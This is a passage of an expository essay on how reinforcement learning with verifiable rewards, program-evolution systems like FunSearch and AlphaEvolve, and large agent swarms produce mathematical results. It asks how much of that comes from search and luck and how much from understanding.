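AlphaCode's selector discarded nearly all of a million programs but did not change the model that wrote them. RLVR uses the selector's results to change the generator, as in cumulative selection, although the feedback is only pass/fail. The digital organisms never evolved EQU with such feedback alone, but RLVR works because a language model can usually solve some of the problems from the start. Like Friedberg's learning machine, RLVR gives every part of a successful attempt the same credit, including steps that contributed nothing.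 This presumably does less harm in RLVR because the model succeeds often enough for many thousands of attempts to distinguish useful steps from useless ones.

### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more often. They compared models before and after training, allowing few or many attempts per problem. In one experiment, they trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model for 450 steps on problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

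| Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, not used in training | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500 | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The trained model solves far more problems when each model gets one attempt, but the base model solves more when each gets 256. Yue and colleagues found the same reversal in other models and in programming and visual problems. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

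The researchers concluded that the training sharpens abilities the base model already has and adds none. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, raised the share of problems solved at least once, at every number of attempts.

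The small amount of feedback in such a run makes this reading plausible. With 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each, 450 steps produce about 460,000 attempts. Each verdict carries at most one bit, so the checker supplied at most 58 kilobytes of information to a model whose parameters take up about 14 gigabytes. Most of the mathematics that the trained model uses must therefore have come from its earlier training, although a little information can still lead a search to something new, as wins and losses did for AlphaZero.

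Some of the evidence does not fit this conclusion. When Yue and colleagues compared six versions of the training, all the trained models scored between 96.4% and 97.4% on MATH500 with 256 attempts, slightly above the base model's 96.2%. In a sample of 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20 and the base model 23, but one of the 20 was a problem the base model never solved.

Yue and colleagues also argued that the trained model's solutions were already present in the base model, because the base model gave them a high average probability per token. They tested this on only two problems, and an average can hide how unlikely a decisive step was. If the probability of one token in a 1,000-token solution falls from 1 to one in a million, the whole solution becomes a million times less likely, but perplexity, the average measure they used, rises by only about 1.4%.

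### How much of it is guessing

Answers to AIME problems are integers from 0 to 999. Someone who guesses uniformly has a one in 1,000 chance of being right each time, so 1,024 guesses include the right answer with probability

1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 64%.

On 30 problems, the guesser would solve about 19 on average, the same number as the trained model, and would solve 23 or more about one time in ten. With this many attempts, the number of correct answers is therefore very weak evidence of ability. Neither model guesses uniformly, but a model that writes down plausible integers after confused reasoning benefits from repeated attempts in much the same way.

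Yue and colleagues had tried to limit guessing by removing the AIME questions that the base model occasionally got right when it answered without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model solved seven of these, each in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The researchers read its successful attempts and found valid reasoning for five of the seven, but could not decide about a sixth. The trained model solved six questions this rarely, four of them with valid reasoning. Guessing therefore accounts for some of both models' rare successes but apparently not for most of them. It also cannot explain the crossing in programming, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing a full set of tests.

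It can be hard to decide whether reasoning is valid. Yue and colleagues print one of the base model's answers as an example of correct reasoning. The problem asks how many people in a town of 900 own all four of certain items. After two failed starts, the model sets up the right equation. It then adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds two more and gets 805 instead of 905. The answer, 73, is correct only because the two errors cancel.

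### Requiring reliability or sound reasoning

One way to discount luck is to require more than one success. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the model's attempts are correct. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, A solves 99.9% of the problems at least once and B still solves 50%. At τ = 0.8, however, Cover@τ is 50% for B and zero for A.

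The two measures are closely related. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1):

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) Cover@τ dτ.

When k is 1, all thresholds count equally. When k is 1,024, 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below about 0.45%, so pass@1,024 is nearly the same for a problem the model solves once in 100 attempts as for one it always solves.

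Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model solved all of them within 8,192 attempts, but a guesser who knew the 30 values would almost certainly have done the same. They also trained the model on five kinds of mathematics problem and tested it on unfamiliar variants. Training with GRPO raised coverage from 14.9% to 22.7% at a threshold of τ = 0.2, and from 1.1% to 12.0% at τ = 0.8. A method designed to keep the model's answers varied reached 33.6% and 23.3% respectively. On the unfamiliar probability problems, the untrained model was well ahead at thresholds below 1% but had lost most of its coverage by 2.5%.

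These results do not refute Yue and colleagues, who asked whether a model can ever solve a problem rather than how dependably it does so. Cover@τ also needs its own chance baseline, because tossing a coin on yes-or-no questions succeeds about half the time and so gets nearly full coverage at τ = 0.4. And Cover@τ discounts a long, correct program found once in 1,000 attempts just as it discounts a correctly guessed small integer, although the program is not a lucky guess in the same way.

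In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, using another language model to check the reasoning several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the base model caught up as attempts increased when only answers counted, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have memorised because they appeared after its training data ended. Training made little difference on two easier benchmarks and none on Minerva.

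Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only right answers should improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use flawed reasoning, which does so 10% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. On average, attempts with correct reasoning score 0.64 above this and flawed ones 0.16 below it, so training tends to make correct reasoning more common. But nearly a third of the right answers (0.08 of the 0.26) come from flawed reasoning, and those attempts earn the same reward. Training can therefore make a mistake more common if it often leads to the right answer.

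### When coverage rises and when it falls

Later experiments suggest that neither sharpening nor expansion happens in every case. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them in several fields. Usually, and especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose while pass@1,024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. On a puzzle task called BoxNet, which Qwen seldom solved at first, training raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's coverage on BoxNet also rose, although its pass@1 fell. On programming contests, Qwen's coverage changed in opposite directions when it was trained on mathematics alone and when the researchers added 5,000 programming problems.

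Training can lower coverage because the same adjustment affects many problems. For example, suppose a benchmark has ten problems, eight of which can be solved only by one method and two only by another. A model that uses the first method in 60% of its attempts and the second in the rest is right 56% of the time, and ten attempts at each problem will solve nearly all of them. If training raises the first method's share to 99%, the model is right 79% of the time, but ten attempts at each problem now solve only about 82% of them, because the model rarely uses the second method.

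Liu (2026) turns this into a theorem in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. If each method is the only way to solve some of the problems, any change in the mixture that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on at least one problem. The base model must also overtake the trained model at large k if the base model's hardest problems depend entirely on methods that score below its average over the whole benchmark. A gain in pass@1 must lower success on some problem exactly when the problems can be weighted so that every method gets the same total score. In the example, this means counting each of the last two problems four times.

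The theorem is weaker than the claim in the paper's subtitle that *every* gain involves a loss. If one method is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it without doing worse on any of them. Liu also assumes a fixed list of methods, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem, so training can only change how often the model uses them. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" largely follows from this assumption. The theorem does not cover a model that learns to carry out a method with fewer mistakes.

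A model can also lose its rare solutions through chance in sampling. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92.3% of the time and so gives no training signal. Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that training on other problems keeps changing the parameters that all problems share, so the rare solution may vanish before training rewards it. Zhou's method keeps the model close to its original behaviour on any problem that the base model fails eight times in a row. In three training runs, this gave higher pass@1 and coverage than ordinary GRPO.

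### The same model with permission to think

Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, found a reason earlier studies disagreed. They took Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that can either reason at length before answering or answer directly, and trained it with reasoning off. They then compared the original and trained models with reasoning off and with reasoning on. The table gives results for 250 of the harder MATH problems, and for 50 problems that the original model had failed 64 times in a row with reasoning off.

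| Model | Reasoning stage | pass@1 | pass@256 | Hard problems with at least one valid solution in 192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | off | 25.8% | 89.6% | 16% |
| After training | off | 62.9% | 92.8% | 52% |
| Before training | on | 61.4% | 92.8% | 50% |
| After training | on | 68.6% | 93.2% | 60% |

Without any training, the original model with its reasoning stage on scores almost the same as the trained model with the stage off. When the stage is off in both models, training seems to more than double the model's ability and to make many hard problems solvable. When it is on in both, training still raised pass@1 by 7.2 points and shortened the answers by a quarter, but it hardly changed coverage at 256 attempts. The ten-point difference on the hard problems is only five problems and could easily be chance.

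On this account, Wen and colleagues saw a real gain in valid solutions, but much of such a gain can come from restoring a habit that the prompt had suppressed. Lin and colleagues show this only for their own small model. Their coverage results come from a single training run of 100 steps, and they note that an earlier project, ProRL, reported lasting gains in coverage from prolonged training on several kinds of task.

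They also tested whether the training only makes the model's most common answers more common. As a control, they rewarded the model for giving its own most common answer, right or wrong. This raised pass@1 by 16.9 points but lowered pass@32 by 4.9, as one would expect from pure sharpening. Rewarding correct answers raised pass@1 by 32.5 points and pass@32 by 7.4. On 121 problems, the original model's most common answer was wrong, but the right one had appeared at least once in 32 attempts. On these problems, training on correct answers raised accuracy by 49.9 points and made the originally most common wrong answer much rarer. The word "sharpening" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the model just gives its most common answers more often, since selecting for correctness can promote an answer that a vote would have rejected.

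### Problems the model had never solved

A long run of failures, like Pythia's on the contest problems, does not prove that a model has no chance of success. Experiments on "unsolvable" problems therefore show how training affects successes too rare to appear in a sample of a given size.

Yang, Zang and colleagues provide the clearest case in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which concerns facts instead of mathematics. They trained three models to answer factual questions without reasoning first, and removed every test question that relied on a fact in the training set. On a set of questions people had typed into Google, Llama-3.1-8B went from 30.2% to 46.4% correct. One or two attempts after training did as well as 16 or 32 before it, although the gap between the results before and after training had narrowed considerably by 256 attempts.

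The original model never gave the right answer to some test questions in 128 attempts. After training, the models answered 6% to 13% of these questions correctly on the first try. Since the training had not supplied the facts, the models presumably already contained them but almost never produced them. Part of the gain may come from better guessing, because a model that learns to name a plausible person or place will sometimes be right.

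The most useful questions to train on were those that the models had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. These made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone gave 83% of the full improvement, compared with 31% for an equal number of questions that the models usually got right. During training, the models occasionally produced right answers to these questions, and rewarding those answers made them more frequent. Training brought no clear gain on SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions on which the models scored about 4% to 5%, probably because right answers turned up too rarely to be rewarded.

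In mathematics and programming, the nearest equivalent is a solution by a method that the base model did not use. Cheng and colleagues sorted solutions to 240 questions by general method, and found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's attempts compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, which is much faster. But a method that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time, so most of these methods may have been rare in the base model rather than new.

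In practice, the distinction can stop mattering. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a trillion to one in two, the base model could "already" solve the problem only in the sense that a monkey can already type *Hamlet*. RLVR cannot produce that improvement by waiting for the solution to turn up. It might do so through easier problems, each of which makes the next a little more likely to be solved, much as the smaller bonuses led the digital organisms to EQU. The model that improved on BoxNet had trained only on mathematics, which shows that practice on some problems can make others solvable.

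### Reliability and understanding

A model that goes from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to solving it nine times in ten has become competent at it. In that sense, RLVR creates competence even where it doesn't enable the model to solve any problem it could never solve before. Before training, the model needed a checker to pick out its rare successes. Afterwards, it often succeeds at the first attempt without one, because the checker's earlier verdicts have shaped what it writes. The argument from numbers therefore explains little about how the finished model succeeds, although it still describes how the model became competent.

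This kind of reliability doesn't establish understanding. The same training made models more reliable at recalling isolated facts, where there is no method to understand. In mathematics, the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. Wen and colleagues found that late in training, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

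The model could already produce the correct solutions before it was trained on them, but that doesn't count against understanding, since practice can lead a student to understanding or just to routine. A better test is to change something in the problem and see whether the model adjusts.

Lin and colleagues took 193 partial solutions, altered one digit in the last step of each, and asked the model to continue. Before training, it still reached the right answer 8.8% of the time. Making it write more without training raised this to 17.9% at best. After 100 steps of training, it recovered between 43% and 53% of the time in three runs. In about half of the recoveries, it mentioned the altered digit almost at once. Training had rewarded only correct final answers, not finding mistakes, so the model had acquired a skill that carries over to solutions it did not write. It still failed in about half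 of the cases, though a careful reader could find the error by redoing one line of arithmetic.

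## Evolving programs and running thousands of agents on open mathematics

Besides training a model on successful attempts, researchers can leave it unchanged and show it the best attempts so far. DeepMind's FunSearch did this with open problems in mathematics, which had no known solutions for the model to have memorised.

### How FunSearch works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, chose problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score. People write an evaluator, which is a program that scores any proposed solution. They also write most of a program that solves the problem, leaving out one short function that makes the important decisions. FunSearch looks for that function by repeating four steps:

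1. It picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring short ones with high scores.
2. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, followed by the empty heading of version 2.
3. A language model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the completed program. It discards the program if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid result, and otherwise stores it with its score.

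FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs to avoid getting stuck on a local peak. Every four hours it deletes the worse half of these populations and restarts each from a good program in one of the surviving populations.

One of the problems concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to zero in every position, counting 3 and 6 as zero. For n = 2, the four lists that contain only 0s and 1s form a cap set, because three of them can add up to 0 or 3 in both positions only if they are all the same. The same construction gives 256 lists for n = 8, and mathematicians had reached 496 by cleverer methods. There are around 3^1,600 possibilities, too many to try them all.

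FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists. It had to write a function that gives each of the 6,561 possible lists a priority. The rest of the program goes through the lists in that order and adds each one that doesn't break the rule. Any function that runs properly therefore produces a valid cap set, and its score is the size of that set, so even the earliest attempts get graded feedback. The evaluator only checks the rule and counts the lists, so it doesn't need a copy of its target as Dawkins's Weasel program did.

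Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of samples at around a million. Only four of 140 runs reached 512, so if each run used a million samples, each success took about 35 million samples. That is far fewer than 3^1,600, partly because FunSearch looks for short programs instead of long lists. A set with a regular structure may have a very short description. For a related problem, a few lines of code generate a set of more than 200,000 lists.

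### What the model, the evaluator and the loop contribute

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports tests in which the researchers removed or replaced one part of FunSearch at a time. They ran each version five times on the task of finding a set of 3,003 lists that helps to build large cap sets.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
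|---|---|
| FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier function in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A single population | 0 of 5 |
| The same starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| No ready-made program around the function | 0 of 5 |
| A different language model, StarCoder | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

With so few runs, the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance. The average size of the sets is better evidence, and it fell most when FunSearch ran without the ready-made program or used the same prompt every time. The version with a fixed prompt is repeated sampling, as in the Large Language Monkeys experiment, so in this task the loop added a good deal to what the model could do by repetition alone.

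The version with random edits tests how much the language model contributes. It kept the evaluator, the loop and the ready-made program, but changed the code by blind mutation. None of its runs came closer than 240 lists to the full set, even after more than 50 million programs and although the researchers had tuned the mutations by hand to make some of FunSearch's best programs reachable. Still, the researchers were surprised by how well random edits did, and credited the rest of the system.

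The model did not need to know much about cap sets to do this. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", and believe it made little use of the problem's context. The clearest insight in the project came from people who read the output. They noticed that one program treated the twelve positions in a list as four groups of three. Rotating the positions within any one group left the program's set unchanged, a symmetry that nobody had asked for. When they restricted the search to sets with that kind of symmetry, they raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with n from 2.2184 to 2.2202. The record before FunSearch was 2.2180.

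That symmetry is partly due to the generator. Fewer than 1% of the full sets for the smaller version of the problem are symmetric, yet all three runs that found a full set found a symmetric one. FunSearch favours short programs, and a model trained on code written by people tends to write regular ones.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, uses the same loop on a larger scale. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system can edit whole files of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch wrote functions of 10 to 20 lines. Its prompts contain earlier programs with their scores and may include equations or research papers. A fast model supplies most of the proposals, and a stronger one occasionally adds better ones.

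AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. The saving matters more for large matrices, because one can apply the scheme repeatedly to blocks within blocks.

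Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples from its language models, where FunSearch needed millions. One reason is a better generator. AlphaEvolve improved with stronger models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones. But as with the programming contests, some of the search now happens within each attempt, and the sample count leaves it out. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program, which then found the 48 multiplications. The system can spend around 100 hours of computing on evaluating a single proposal, so one sample may lead to a very large number of numerical trials.

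AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about three quarters of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about a fifth. People still had to define success. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later study that used AlphaEvolve, notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. Providing it can be a large share of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions.

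### Evolution compared with plain sampling

If good results come mainly from the model and the evaluator, then sampling many programs and keeping the best should do nearly as well as evolving them. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Because AlphaEvolve is not public, they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. They compared it with two simple methods, spending $20 per problem on each. One method sampled programs independently. The other showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores.

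| Problem (higher is better) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sampling with earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles packed into a square | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Smallest triangle among points spread over a region | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |

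Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling with earlier programs did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so a few of these results might change with more runs. AlphaEvolve scored 593 on the sphere problem, far ahead of all three methods, but it probably used a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

The way people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. On a problem called the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods had improved the best bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. This improvement was about 20 times as large as the earlier one. Hints also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found the best circle packing in all three runs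 when its prompt included expert advice, but in only one of three without it.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) objects that these simple methods do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any field that Gideoni and colleagues tested, and that they do worse in the three fields it examines. The simple methods may still be competitive, since a competitive method need not win consistently.

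Other experiments favour the loop more clearly. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, and allowed each method 64 proposals per run. Evolution kept improving as it used up its proposals, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few. In a search for quantum error-correcting codes, *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) found that ten times as many random candidates gave only 1.7 times the improvement. The language model saw that the best code so far kept its two variables apart, and proposed a family of codes with one variable in each part. Random edits could not have made that change in one step. However, the search methods had unequal budgets, so the experiment does not measure exactly how much the model added.

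The difference between these results may depend on how much optimisation a single program can do. A program that packs circles can run its own optimiser, which nudges the circles thousands of times and keeps the improvements. Because the program already uses graded feedback, an outer loop has less to add. When a program is just a fixed rule, as in the mobile network, improvements have to come from rewriting the rule, and it helps to start from a good one.

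### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since 1934 mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth force. About 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model that can use tools and message each other, found the proof in 88 hours.

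The published proof is 166 pages long, far longer than any given text the agents could expect to reach by typing blindly, like the monkeys. Suppose they had made 10^15 blind attempts, typing statistically typical English with an entropy rate of 0.863 bits per character. Since 10^15 is about 2^49.8, they could expect to reach a given text of 49.8/0.863, or about 58 characters. They actually produced about 130 billion tokens, or perhaps 5 × 10^11 characters. If a new attempt began at every character, they could expect to reach a given text of only about 45 characters.

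This illustrates how little a large number of attempts can do by itself, but it does not set a bound, because any valid proof would have counted, however it was worded. For blind typing to find a proof of 100,000 characters in 10^15 attempts, about one in 10^15 of all typical English texts of that length would have to be a valid proof. It is hard to believe the fraction is that high, but nobody can calculate it.

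The agents' attempts were also far from independent. OpenAI gave groups different versions of the problem, so some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down. OpenAI also set the system some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved one version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

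The 10,000 agents averaged about 270 messages and 13 million tokens each, more than 150 times as much text as Ultra-CC wrote in a typical attempt at an olympiad problem. Their work was closer to a large research project than to 10,000 random guesses.

In 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought that proving theorems was outside FunSearch's scope, because nobody knew how to score a partial proof in enough detail. A proof checker gives only pass/fail feedback. OpenAI does not describe a scoring program for the Navier–Stokes work either. The agents and Codex had to choose which unfinished ideas to pursue, and the Euler problem served as an intermediate step, much as subproblems did for the Logic Theorist. So the same models did much of both the generating and the selecting. At the end, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

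### The human ideas behind the proof

The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces their method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a cascade that breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined layers required a force that was not smooth, which the prize problem does not allow. The remaining step was to build a cascade with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

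Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working along the same lines with the help of AI, and announced results on the Euler equations 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour about their work prompted its effort, but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before publication. The company cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the company's Euler proof used completely different means from theirs, while its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method.

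Whoever is right in that dispute, the agents started from a promising human strategy. This greatly reduced the search but left a step that specialists had not managed to complete.

### Hundreds of problems with three hours each

A month later OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and that each result took on average about three hours of the computing an ordinary ChatGPT Pro user gets. They estimate this very roughly at one to 20 million tokens, too few for another run of 10,000 agents. According to OpenAI, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 6% of those it tried, and solved special cases of another 27%.

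If the model solves 6% of the problems with a few hours of work on each, then p is already high for those problems, and the number of attempts explains little. A critic could object that the selection now takes place among problems, since thousands of failures are set aside, but picking out the solved problems afterward does not explain how the model solved them.

One paper in the release, which came from a longer effort than the rest, concerned the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says where the important zeros of a certain function lie, and so how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of these zeros lie in the outer quarter of the region where they might have been. In November, Alpöge proved the full hypothesis, working with Anthropic's internal Claude models (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

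### Ten billion billion elliptic curves

The best recent example of brute force in mathematics is the search for elliptic curves of high rank. Elliptic curves are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions are needed to generate all the others. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and in 2024 the record was a curve of rank at least 29. Once someone has found enough independent solutions, a computer can certify the record, so the search has a reliable way to select successful attempts.

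In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell, working with Claude, found curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports an estimate that searchers, many of them using AI, have since examined about 10^19 curves and found three of rank at least 32. That is one success in about 3 × 10^18 curves, roughly the chance that a monkey typing 13 characters at random on 27 keys would produce a given string.

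All the record curves come from a technique that Noam Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular kind of surface to obtain curves of unusually high rank. For years only Elkies's own surface was useful for this, but from August onward Samuel Li, a microchip engineer and amateur number theorist, found several others. The huge number of attempts would have achieved little without a method for generating candidate curves that a human mathematician had designed.

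In *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, Epoch AI set a rank of 30 as a challenge for AI, hoping that a solution would involve "a useful new idea". It later marked the problem as solved by AI. Lewis Combes, who helped to find one of the rank-32 curves, had half expected a stream of new records from some unpublished method, but he sees no sign that anyone has such a method. We can't tell from a correct answer to a hard problem whether it came from a new idea or only a large search, even when the problem was chosen in the hope of prompting a new idea.

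### Counterexamples as a sign of brute force

If AI mathematics consisted mainly of searches like this one, we might expect it to produce mostly counterexamples. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all objects of some kind, and a computer can often check candidates quickly, whereas a proof must cover every case.

OpenAI's October release does not fit this expectation. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among its 372 results, or 21%, and describe most of the results as general proofs.

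The category is only a rough guide to how someone found a result. The Navier–Stokes proof is a kind of counterexample, because it refutes the claim that smooth flows stay smooth. But it took 166 pages of argument, and no computer could have found it by checking one flow after another. Conversely, a general proof may come from a long mechanical check of cases. The figure is evidence against the simplest brute-force explanation, at least for this release, but it doesn't measure how much searching went into each result.

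### Whether the proofs show understanding

Many mathematicians thought the Navier–Stokes proof taught them little. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, but he thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

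Lean cannot show whether anyone understands why a proof works, because it checks only that the conclusion follows. It would accept a valid proof typed at random by a monkey. People must also confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended, since a correct proof of the wrong statement doesn't solve the original problem.

Maynard and Gómez-Serrano were talking about what people can learn from the proof, not what the system understood. A mathematician may understand a subject well and write about it badly. Still, if understanding means grasping why one's method works, we would expect a system that understands to be able to pick out the main idea when asked. An unreadable paper is some evidence that the system lacks this understanding, though weak evidence if nobody asked for a readable one.

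Aaronson (2026), by contrast, is confident in *The Mathocalypse* that the 372 papers contain clever new ideas, and that mathematicians who understood them could do many new things with them. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central. One candidate is the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm could tell if any given equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had hoped to reduce this to the case of whole numbers, which was settled in 1970, by using a certain kind of formula to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof does not use such a formula.

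The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. Leech and colleagues cite a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality, and the paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together. But the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis. Human mathematicians also often make progress by combining known methods, and we do not usually conclude that they failed to understand those methods.

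There is also some evidence that the agents can adapt, which is a better test than a single success. They applied what they had learned from the Euler equations to the Navier–Stokes equations, where viscosity makes the problem quite different. But OpenAI's researchers chose that route and gave them the Euler solution, so the agents do not deserve all the credit for seeing the connection.

Outsiders can't examine most of these attempts. OpenAI published its prompts and short summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results. Without the failed attempts, readers can't easily tell whether a system saw early on why an approach would work or tried hundreds and kept the one that worked.

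The mathematician Terence Tao has a different worry, which applies whether or not the systems understand anything. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he warns that even a rumour can now set off a massive AI effort to "flatten" a problem before the research around it has reached its full potential. Mathematicians value open problems partly for the theories they develop while trying to solve them, and they may never develop those theories if a problem is solved in 88 hours.

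## Neural networks found by drawing weights at random

Every language model discussed so far got its parameters, also called weights, from gradient descent. This procedure calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the network's error on the training examples. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. One can instead draw the weights at random, as if the monkey typed the network rather than its output, and keep only the networks that pass a test.

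### Guess and check

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew network weights at random to find out why networks generalise, meaning why they do well on examples they were not trained on. A network usually has far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit those examples perfectly, and some of those settings fail on new ones. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that the settings that generalise are more common than those that don't. Most researchers had thought instead that gradient descent happens to steer toward the settings that generalise.

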